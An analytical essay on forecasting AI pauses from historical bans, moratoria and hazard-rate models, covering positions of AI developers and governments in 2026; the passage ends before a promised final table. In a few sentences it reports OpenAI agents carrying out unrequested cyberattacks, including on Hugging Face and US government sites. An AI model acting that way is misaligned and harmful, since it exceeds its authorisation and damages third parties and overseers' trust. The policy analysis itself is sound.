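| Restriction | Visible infrastructure or use? | Few people want it? | One body decides? | Quick, large, irreplaceable advantage? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American encryption exports | No | No | At home only | Yes | Government gave up by 2000 |
| British machinery exports | Partly: machines were heavy, but plans and workers were easy to move | No | At home only | Yes | Widely evaded; ended in 1843 |
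| Chemical weapons | Use is; production is partly | Mostly | No | No | Mostly held, with serious violations |
| Biological weapons | No | Mostly | No | No | Mostly held, with a large secret violation |
| Blinding lasers | Injuries are; devices are not | Yes | No | No | Held so far |
| Modified crops in the EU | Fields are | Many consumers don't; some farmers do | Largely | No | Little grown, much imported |

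Advantage and demand both fit the outcomes, which is unsurprising because people usually want what gives them an advantage. Central control, Sandberg's third condition, does not fit. A single government decided each export restriction, one on encryption and one on machinery, and both failed, while the weapons bans mostly held across many states. The condition fits these two failures better if it requires the deciding body to have authority over everyone who could use the technology, which neither Washington nor London had. But then it doesn't explain the weapons bans, because no body has that authority over weapons either.

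Six cases are too few to establish a rule. A feature assigned at random to two of them would match the two failures one time in 15, and a forecaster who tried four such features would have a 24 percent chance of finding at least one match. The people who proposed the rules also chose many of the cases. Sandberg drew his conditions from a survey that included every case except machinery, so only machinery is a new test of them. Barnett and colleagues cite both failures, so neither is a new test of their claim. The bans that held could refute it only if the advantage in one of those cases was large after all.

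Sandberg's survey also covers bans on margarine and recreational drugs. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy producers lobbied for the ban. It could last because people had butter, as the Mechanize view would predict. Bans on recreational drugs have failed to stop widespread production and use, as both views would predict, but they drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs. Sandberg infers that bans affect research and commerce more than they affect the technologies themselves, because researchers usually work openly and need funding, and businesses avoid legal risk. Forecasts of whether laboratories will obey a rule should therefore not rely on how often drug dealers break the law.

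There is better evidence that visibility matters. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver them. It rates how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions, and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. An agreement needs more inspection when the versions are hard to tell apart, and inspectors might see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. Where the versions looked alike and use was widespread, as with drones and cyber weapons, states almost never reached an agreement. The main exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

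The features that make technologies comparable can change within a few years. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets kept missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. A forecaster should therefore rate a technology as it was when people tried to restrict it.

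### How much competition between states matters

Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism implies that countries adopt technologies faster when they compete harder. Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System*, using data on 20 major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, from 1820 to 2008. Their main analysis has 82,567 observations, each recording the growth in one technology's use per person in one country in one year.

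They measured competition indirectly, by how unevenly countries shared population, military forces and spending, steel production and energy use. When a few countries hold most of these resources, the others have less to gain from trying to keep up. When resources are spread more evenly, disputes are more common and a government has more reason to fear falling behind. It may then be more willing to overrule the industries and landowners who would lose from a new technology.

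A fall of one standard deviation in concentration, a typical-sized change, was associated with a rise in yearly growth from 4.26 to 5.6 percent, which shortens the time use per head takes to double from about 17 years to about 13. If concentration rises by the same amount, the same model implies growth of about 2.9 percent, so weaker competition slows adoption considerably without stopping it.

Sweden shows how this might work. Its parliament had debated and rejected state money for railways for more than 25 years. Soon after the Crimean War began in October 1853, it agreed to pay for main lines, which supporters compared to fortifications. Engineers planned the routes with defence in mind. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

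The large number of observations makes the result look more precise than it is, because concentration has only one value each year and thousands of observations from that year share it. Milner and Solstad's test on 188 yearly averages is better. In that test, concentration alone accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in worldwide adoption. But the years are not independent, because both series change slowly. Changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption, and the reverse did not hold. This supports their case, although something else could still have caused both.

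The study also can't show whether competition defeats bans. Many countries came to use all 20 technologies, so the data include none that the world refused. The data also cover adoption, not invention, and Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and when people invented these 20. The result is a reason to think a restraint is less likely to hold when power is spreading among rivals, but it doesn't show how much less likely.

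### Rating advantage before looking at outcomes

Drago complains that nothing could refute the narrowed Mechanize claim, not even a technology that arrived early, because a defender can say it offered no decisive advantage. His example is the American moon landings, which a government achieved outside normal economic incentives. He says Mechanize dismisses the programme as useless, although it gave the makers of integrated circuits an early and stable market.

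He also points out that whether a technology is irreplaceable can depend on what people chose to develop earlier. For a long time nothing could replace coal and oil cheaply. Governments and investors then supported renewable energy before it could compete, and now it often can.

To rate a technology's advantage in advance, a researcher first picks a date, such as the year someone proposed a ban, and describes each technology using only documents from before then. Several raters then separately answer three questions. If one country adopted the technology and an equal rival did not, how far ahead would the adopter be in output or military strength after ten years? How soon would the lead appear? How much of that lead could the rival match with the best substitute available at the time?

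The researcher can combine the answers into a score. If a technology would give a 10 percent lead in output and a substitute could supply four-fifths of that, the remaining lead is 2 percent. The researcher sets the threshold for a "decisive" advantage, perhaps 5 percent, before seeing any scores, and looks up the outcomes last. If the raters disagree widely about a technology, the researcher reports the result both with and without it.

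Raters will recognise famous cases and remember how they ended. One remedy is to use estimates made at the time, from sources such as staff studies and budget requests. These will sometimes be wrong. Delegates at The Hague in 1899, for instance, did not foresee how hard it would be to defend against air attack. But governments decide whether to hold back based on the advantage they expect, and a forecaster looking at a new technology has no better evidence.

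This method could change the table. The "no" for chemical weapons under large advantage reflects what people learned later. In the 1920s many military writers expected gas to be decisive in the next war, so raters using documents from 1925 might have given a "yes". Armies' restraint in the Second World War would then count against the Mechanize claim, at least for battlefield use.

### How far back the class should reach

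The Mechanize essay uses the Aztecs as evidence that societies converge, so its critics may fairly cite premodern societies that diverged. In *No True Scotland* (2026), Maas argues that there is no good rule for dismissing such cases as irrelevant to modern technology, as people often do. He considers five ways to define a "true" technological civilisation and rejects each.

There are four possible criteria for deciding which societies count as civilisations. The first is familiar signs such as stone monuments and standing armies. But if a society counts only when it has certain technologies, the claim that all civilisations develop those technologies is circular. The second, lasting works of art, favours societies that used durable materials. The Kushan empire's wooden towers near modern Peshawar, which were at least 400 feet tall, burned down completely. The third, how well a society served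 its people, would exclude many oppressive states that were technically advanced. The fourth, resilience, fails because supposedly less advanced peoples sometimes outlasted or defeated empires.

Maas takes the fifth restriction more seriously. It counts only societies whose technologies helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. But historians disagree about whether the main cause was coal, population, printing, a culture of improvement or something else, and each answer makes a different set of earlier technologies relevant. He therefore proposes including premodern cases and then deciding how much weight each deserves, though he accepts that we can learn more from recent societies that resemble ours.

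His argument matters most for claims about what is possible. One well-documented exception from any century refutes the claim that every complex society must develop a certain technology. His argument matters much less for estimating whether modern governments can maintain a ban. That estimate requires cases in which people knew of a technology, wanted it and tried to stop it, and premodern records seldom show all three.

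Scharre and Lamberth classify seven of the entries on their list as premodern. Three of these have unknown outcomes, and two of the other four succeeded. The success rate is 62 percent without these cases and 61 percent with them. A forecaster can therefore accept Maas's rule and give each premodern case perhaps a fifth of the weight of a modern one, and the estimate will hardly change.

### Combining a broad and a narrow class

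A forecaster can combine evidence from a broad class and a narrow one. Suppose restrictions held in 40 percent of a broad class, but in only one of the six cases that closely resemble the new technology. The forecaster might give the broad class as much weight as ten close cases. Ten cases at 40 percent give four successes, so the pooled estimate is (4 + 1)/(10 + 6), or 31 percent. The broad class should exclude the six close cases so that they aren't counted twice.

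The weight should depend on how much success rates vary between narrow classes. If they are all close to 40 percent, a result of one in six is probably bad luck and the broad class deserves a lot of weight. If they vary widely, the broad rate reveals little about any one of them. A standard formula for the weight is

w = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

where m is the broad rate and s is the standard deviation of the narrow classes' true rates, which is roughly how far they typically lie from m. A weight of ten corresponds to a typical difference of about 15 percentage points.

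| Typical difference between narrow classes | Broad class counts as | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Broad class ignored | 0 cases | 17% |
| 24 points | 3 cases | 24% |
| 15 points | 10 cases | 31% |
| 10 points | 23 cases | 35% |
| Close cases ignored | Unlimited | 40% |

Every reasonable weight gives an answer between 17 and 40 percent. The small number of cases adds uncertainty. Even with the weight fixed at ten, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between about 14 and 51 percent.

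Pooling also limits how much a forecaster can shift the estimate by picking a convenient class. The two small classes in Scharre and Lamberth's list had success rates of 25 and 88 percent. If we combine each with the rest of the list, weighted as ten cases, the estimates become 53 and 69 percent. Ten is a more sensible weight than the full number of entries because the entries are not independent. Four concern chemical weapons, and later bans often built on earlier ones.

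A forecaster should write down the exclusion rules before looking at outcomes. The rules should specify which features a case must have, who will rate them and on what evidence. They should also specify whether several agreements on one weapon count once or several times, and how to treat restrictions that ended because the technology became obsolete. Vaynman and Volpe set a good example by publishing their rules and codebook. They excluded components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only support weapons, although including most of these would have strengthened their case.

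Forecasters can also restore the excluded cases to see how much the result changes. Scharre and Lamberth exclude three cases with unknown outcomes and find a success rate of 61 percent. With those cases included, the rate would be between 57 and 64 percent, so excluding them makes little difference. If restoring a few cases would reverse a forecast, the forecaster should publish both results.

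## Precedents cited for and against an AI pause

By December 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for limits on the AI industry, while President Trump had refused to slow it. People on all sides cite past technologies, often to support different proposals. A pause halts a defined kind of AI development for a period, and the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is a precedent for one. A slowdown lowers the pace of development without halting it, and the rules that made American reactors slow and costly to build are a precedent for that.

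### Proposals and refusals as of December 2026

The strictest proposal is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for one in October 2025. The signatories want the ban to stay in place until the public strongly supports building superintelligence and a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers will do so safely and keep it under control. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The statement sets no end date, and people could argue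 for years about whether a consensus was broad enough.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of the leading developers asked for less than a pause. They requested American support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. They wrote that the world lacks such tools today, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

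Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed his position during 2026. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially. He thought powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. He thought denying those states advanced chips would make only a slight slowdown possible.

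By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), from November, he still rejected a halt, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves AI.

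Anthropic has started with a small limit of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on improving later ones. Amodei said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

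The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants a full stop, considers the 14 days extremely inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both figures are upper limits because older models can continue to help with research during each wait.

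On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

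They do suggest a measure: perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for comparing models this way eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit because it misses what models learn in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training where they practise tasks such as writing code. He added that perplexity is easy to game, and that a cap on it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning.

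Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much such a cap could slow progress. It compares downloadable models that have the same perplexity but were released at different times. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best downloadable models. If that ratio applied to the leading companies, a capability two years away would take just under four years to arrive under a cap, with a range of 2.7 to 5.7 years given the uncertainty in the estimate. Ivanov warns that the ratio may not transfer, and treats a halving of speed as the most a cap could do, so the delay may well be shorter.

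Governments have agreed to much less. In September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That month Trump and President Xi Jinping of China also agreed to share information on AI dangers. But Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). After the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine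 Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

### Heninger and Barnett on a pause lasting decades

None of these proposals names a period of decades, although the October 2025 ban could last that long. In 2023, two researchers argued about what a pause of that length would require. One of them, Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, worried at the time that a pause might last too long. He divided past moratoria into those that were soon lifted, as with recombinant DNA, and those that became open-ended bans, as with human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests. He thought existing institutions might hold AI back for 50 years by adding one regulation after another. He expected a much longer pause to require something like a global police state, because research could move to permissive countries and better algorithms would eventually let people build powerful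 AI on a personal computer.

Jeffrey Heninger, who had investigated resisted technologies for AI Impacts, asked readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that Americans would not complete any newly begun reactor until 2023. Regulation made reactors uneconomic while the rest of the economy kept growing, but the listener might have guessed that a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship was coming. Heninger thought the same could happen to AI.

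He responded to the worry about permissive countries by arguing that innovation in most industries happens in one or a few cities. If regulation destroys such a cluster, he argued, it does not usually reappear abroad, so one country's rules can slow a technology everywhere. Russia and China approved Covid-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because, he argued, the best medical research had stayed in the West. He also thought that preventing an invention was much easier than preventing people from copying it.

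Barnett and Heninger disagree much less once both state a time window. Barnett granted that ordinary regulation might sustain a pause for 50 years. Heninger granted that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about that length, and that it supports conclusions about a 100-year pause much better than about a 1,000-year one. Over the longest periods, Heninger doubted that a police state would outlast milder institutions, because either would have to persuade each new generation to maintain it.

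Most of Heninger's precedents are cases in which restraint held, so, like AI Impacts' collection, they don't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Critics also objected that AI pays off far sooner than nuclear power. A company can train a model and start selling it within a year, so governments have more to lose by blocking it. One reply at the time was that governments did not yet expect a decisive advantage from AI. The evidence given was that Britain's overall strategy document mentioned AI 15 times and nuclear matters 43 times. That reply looks weak now that an American president says the country's lead over China in AI should be protected.

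The argument about clusters has also become weaker. It works best when one country has nearly all the expertise, but both the United States and China now have strong AI industries. If American rules destroyed the American industry, China's would remain, and some of the researchers who lost their jobs might join it.

Barnett's argument depends on how fast algorithms would improve during a pause. Suppose that building a dangerous system today takes 100,000 advanced chips, and that better methods halve the number every year. After ten years about 100 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have little chance of finding them all. Heninger expected progress to slow dramatically under a long pause, because money and talent would go elsewhere. If the halving took four years, the system would still need about 18,000 chips after a decade, enough to fill a large data centre. Neither could measure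 this rate, because nobody has yet paused AI research for long enough to see how the rate changes.

Barnett's 2023 view is compatible with the later Mechanize essay, because a 50-year pause that eventually collapses would be a failure by the essay's standard. Such a pause would also be longer than anything Altman or Amodei has asked for.

### Short moratoria

Several current proposals would delay AI development by months or years, so their closest precedents are moratoria of similar length. The table includes the three best-known moratoria that took effect and one request that developers ignored.

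| Moratorium | Who held back | Length | How it ended | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists worldwide, at the request of 11 American colleagues | 7 months | A conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety guidelines | From 1976, American federal rules required containment in laboratories with federal funding |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing | In 1963 the three signed a treaty that allowed only underground tests |
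| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Researchers with American federal funding | 38 months | The government set up a review process | Experts had to review risky projects before the government funded them |
| Training beyond GPT-4, 2023 | No leading developer | None | It never began | More public debate, but no halt to training |

Paul Berg and ten other biologists feared that some bacteria altered with recombinant DNA, which researchers splice together from different organisms, might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. They asked for a halt to only the most worrying experiments until scientists could meet and agree on precautions. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. Complying was easy because few laboratories could do the work, nobody was yet selling a product, and the wait was short.

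The test moratorium is a better precedent for rivals holding back together. It began badly, because the United States rushed through 37 tests in the seven weeks beforehand. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with dozens of explosions, including the largest ever, so it had evidently used part of the pause to prepare. A forecaster judging the moratorium in 1962 would have recorded a collapse. Barnett, who counted it among those that became bans, was also right, since none of the three countries has tested above ground since the 1963 treaty.

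Gain-of-function research makes a virus more dangerous to study it. The American pause covered work on influenza, SARS and MERS, but it applied only to federal funding, so privately funded work and work in other countries could continue. It affected 21 projects at first, and officials later exempted ten of them. The policy lasted 38 months, but not all of the research stopped for that long.

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Measured by whether training stopped, as the signatories asked, the request failed. Google announced in May that it was training a clearly stronger model, Gemini, and released it in December. A forecaster who looked only at releases could mistakenly record the request as a success, because nobody released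 a clearly stronger model in the six months after the letter.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He writes that studying the risks of advanced AI on that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more informative. If he is right, a pause now would be more like the 1974 pause, when scientists had a definite job to finish.

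The table lists only famous cases, and nobody has counted the unsuccessful requests by scientists or campaigners, so it does not establish that moratoria take effect three times in four. The two research moratoria ended because new rules were ready, not because they broke down. A hazard rate calculation should therefore treat both as censored cases and count only the test moratorium as a failure.

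OpenAI has since provided two small precedents. It halted training in July 2026 after its agents attacked the start-up Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Condon reports that it halted training again in September and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Constantin quotes the company as saying that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". These pauses show that a leading developer can stop despite competition. They are weaker evidence that one would stop for the sake of a general agreement, because OpenAI was dealing with faults in its own systems that could have harmed its business.

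### Rating AI as a target of restriction

Some past bans held because the technology needed visible infrastructure, few people wanted it, or it gave its users little advantage. The table rates AI on six features related to those conditions. The ratings are rough judgements, and the features don't deserve equal weight.

| Feature | AI in December 2026 | Effect on a restriction | A similar past case |
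|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Few chipmakers; large, power-hungry sites | Helps | Nuclear reactors |
| Leading developers | A handful, mostly in two countries | Helps | Recombinant DNA in 1974 |
| Demand | Very large | Hurts | Recreational drugs |
| Early profits | Companies already sell AI widely | Hurts | Encryption in the 1990s |
| Copyable software | Anyone with a finished model's files can copy them | Hurts | Encryption in the 1990s |
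| Rivalry between states | Intense between the United States and China | Hurts | Nuclear weapons |

AI does worse on this list than most successfully banned weapons. Writing on Verfassungsblog in 2022, Maas found several of the helpful features weak or missing in AI, including public aversion. Public aversion may have grown since then, given the breadth of the October 2025 coalition and the poll its organisers cited, in which Americans said they did not want superintelligence. Maas regards restraint as a backup strategy with uncertain prospects and suggests that lawyers look beyond treaties, for instance at ways to redirect investment in the hardware AI depends on.

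The best argument that AI could still be restrained is that few companies can make the hardware it depends on. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. A government that wanted to limit large training runs could start by tracking chips from a few factories to a few hundred large sites. Heninger similarly argued in 2023 that only a few actors need to cooperate, because several stages of the supply chain depend on one or a few companies. The US government had no comparable way to control encryption in the 1990s, because anyone with an ordinary computer could write and run the code.

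Hardware controls work much better before training than after. Building a frontier model takes a very large number of chips for months, but running a copy takes far fewer. If someone steals or publishes a dangerous model's files, a limit on data centres will only restrict how many copies people can run. A forecaster should therefore rate a rule against training new models separately from a rule against using existing ones.

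AI is also hard to inspect. Satellites can find a data centre, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve customers of a permitted one. AI therefore belongs with the technologies that are widely used and whose uses are hard to tell apart, on which Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements. Inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing without learning trade or military secrets, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments to develop tools for this. If such tools are developed, AI could change category within a few years, as ballistic missiles did between 1964 and the early 1970s.

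Large profits make restraint expensive, but investors may not punish every attempt at it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the wait costs the company little. A year-long halt, with data centres idle and lenders waiting for repayment, would test investors far more.

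Rivalry is probably the most serious obstacle to a pause. Milner and Solstad present evidence that countries adopt technologies faster when power is more evenly spread, which suggests that a restriction would be harder to maintain if China drew level with the United States. Amodei argues against a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states will build AI first. But two hostile powers observed the nuclear test moratorium for nearly three years, even with a third nuclear state outside the agreement. A short pause between rivals is therefore possible, though the Soviet preparations to resume testing show why each side would want to inspect the other.

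### Forecasts that affect what they predict

A developer deciding whether to slow down will consider what its rivals are likely to do, so a widely believed forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Merton, the sociologist who studied independent discoveries, called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money.

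Suppose the directors of an AI company with one rival assign a value of 10 to both companies holding back, 6 to racing whatever the rival does, and 0 to holding back alone. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back has an expected value of 10p, so the directors should do it only if p is above 60 percent. Both companies will race if they both believe a forecast of 40 percent, and hold back if they both believe a forecast of 80 percent.

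If the directors instead value racing at 12, they should race even if they are sure that the rival won't, so no forecast could change their decision. Many inevitability claims therefore depend partly on whether developers would prefer joint restraint to a race if they could count on it. The statements of 2026 suggest that some would. Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, and Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Such statements are easy to make, however, and a company that intended to race would also benefit from sounding willing to stop.

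Forecasts have contributed to an arms race before. In the late 1950s American officials and politicians predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed by 1961 that it had only a handful, but the United States had already begun a large build-up, and the Soviet Union later responded with its own. Amodei's January essay could have had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Amodei, one of the most safety-minded chief executives, considered slowing down untenable, so a rival who read the essay had good reason to expect Anthropic to keep going.

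A forecast can also prompt people to act in ways that make it wrong, as Kennedy's warning about 25 nuclear powers may have done. A confident forecast of a pause could lead AI developers to rush to finish training runs before the pause began, much as the United States rushed to carry out nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium.

A forecaster with influential readers should therefore estimate how they will respond to the forecast. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a pause would be 10 percent if everyone thought it impossible, and that it rises by 6 points for every 10 points in a forecast that people believe. A published forecast of 10 percent would be too low, because it would raise the true chance to 16 percent. The only accurate forecast would be 25 percent, because 10 + 0.6 × 25 = 25. Someone who published 50 percent to encourage restraint would raise the true chance to 40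 percent but overstate it, and readers would trust the next forecast less.

In the example of the two companies, more than one forecast could prove right, and a single number would not show this. The forecaster should publish conditional estimates, such as the chance that American developers pause if China accepts inspections and the chance if it refuses. Readers can then see which decisions, including their own, the outcome depends on.

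## A worked forecast for an AI pause

Current proposals for an AI pause range from a company's two-week wait to an open-ended ban, so a forecaster has to choose one before estimating anything. The example here is a halt by the two leading countries. The dates and the limit on computing power are illustrative.

1. Will the United States and China both halt training runs that use more computing power than any run completed before 2027, starting by 31 December 2030, and keep the halt in force for at least six months?
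2. If they do, will the halt last at least another five years?
3. Will the world reach 31 December 2076 without anyone having built superintelligence?

Both governments would have to enforce the halt on their own developers, so a company's voluntary pause would not count. The six-month minimum also excludes delays as short as Anthropic's 14-day wait.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. The first question is similar but covers only the limit on training, so governments could satisfy it with a weaker agreement.

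### Separating adoption from duration

Let a be the chance that the two governments adopt the halt, and h the yearly hazard rate after the first six months. The chance that they adopt it and it lasts another five years is a × exp(−5h). The table uses illustrative values for a and h.

| | Hazard of 5% a year | Hazard of 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of adoption | 4% | 2% |
| 20% chance of adoption | 16% | 7% |

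For a five-year pause, the adoption estimate matters more than the hazard rate. Raising the adoption estimate from 5 to 20 percent quadruples the answer, while raising the hazard rate by the same 15 percentage points cuts it roughly in half. The hazard rate matters more for pauses longer than about nine years.

Records of past bans can inform only the hazard rate, because a ban has to exist before it can hold or fail. Scharre and Lamberth rated 61 percent of past attempts to control weapons as at least generally successful, but most of those attempts were rules already adopted. Using 61 percent as the chance of a lasting AI pause ignores the chance that no pause is adopted, and gives an answer 4 to 33 times as high as those in the table.

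A forecaster has to estimate adoption from what governments want and are doing, and the evidence from autumn 2026 is mostly discouraging. Before the September summit, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts did not expect a deal to slow AI. The two presidents agreed only to share information about AI's dangers. Afterwards, analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) described AI as both a shared risk and an area of competition between the two countries. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now want limits, so a government that imposed them might meet less resistance from industry than it would have a year earlier.

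We can estimate the hazard rate from the three short moratoria that took effect, on recombinant DNA, nuclear tests and gain-of-function research. They lasted 79 months in total, and only the one on nuclear tests collapsed. One failure in 6.6 years is a rate of 15 percent a year, which would give the halt a 47 percent chance of lasting another five years. But with only one failure, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 72 percent a year, so the illustrative range of 5 to 20 percent is much narrower than the record justifies.

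Adoption and duration may also have a common cause, since a disaster could persuade governments to adopt a halt and then make them reluctant to lift it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happened, the experts thought there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15 percent chance of such an event by 2031.

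Suppose governments would adopt a halt with a 40 percent chance after such a disaster and a 5 percent chance without one, and that the hazard rate for the halt ending would be 5 percent a year after a disaster and 20 percent otherwise. The overall chance of adoption is then 10 percent, and almost 60 percent of adopted halts follow a disaster. The chance that governments adopt a halt and it lasts another five years is 6.2 percent. A forecaster who averaged the survival chances over all possible futures, most of which include neither a disaster nor a halt, and multiplied the result by the chance of adoption would get only 4.4 percent. The duration estimate should cover only the futures in which governments adopt a halt.

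### A hazard rate that rises as training gets cheaper

A constant hazard rate is probably too optimistic for AI. As chips get cheaper, a forbidden training run becomes easier to pay for and hide. As methods improve, developers can match a forbidden model without exceeding the limit, so governments have less reason to keep the limit.

If the hazard rate starts at h₀ and doubles every d years, the chance of surviving T years is

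exp(−(h₀ × d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1))

If the rate at which a halt ends starts at an illustrative 2 percent a year and doubles every two years, it reaches 11 percent after five years and 64 percent after ten. The halt has a 76 percent chance of lasting five years but only 17 percent of lasting ten. With a constant rate of 2 percent, those chances would be 90 and 82 percent. Two forecasters who differ only on whether the rate grows could therefore nearly agree about five years and strongly disagree about ten.

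| Hazard rate, starting at 2% a year | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 90% | 82% |
| Doubles every 4 years | 85% | 58% |
| Doubles every 2 years | 76% | 17% |
| Doubles every year | 41% | under 0.1% |
| Doubles every 8 months | 3% | under 0.1% |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better training methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil co-wrote both this paper and the later Mechanize essay. The paper's data end in 2023, and progress may well be faster now that AI helps with the research.

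*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Rising costs keep the newest models in the hands of a few companies. But a halt would hold the frontier at a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching a fixed level has been falling.

The hazard rate does not necessarily double each time the cost of a forbidden run halves, because many people who could afford one would not want it or would expect to get caught. If the cost must fall eightfold before the hazard rate doubles, and the cost halves every eight months, the hazard rate doubles every two years. The eightfold figure is a guess about behaviour that no existing measurement of algorithms can confirm.

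The halt might also slow the research that would make the halt harder to enforce, as Heninger expected. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to cover dangerous research as well as training, but they accept that new development methods could make the agreement less effective. A limit on training alone would probably slow research less.

Governments could instead keep lowering the limit. If they halved it every eight months, it would be about 1/180 of its original level after five years. Inspectors who had started with a few hundred large sites would then have to monitor many ordinary data centres.

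### Which choice changes the answer most

The next table shows how the forecast varies with the time window, the description of the pause and the class of past cases. The adoption chances, 20 percent for at least one government and 10 percent for both, are illustrative.

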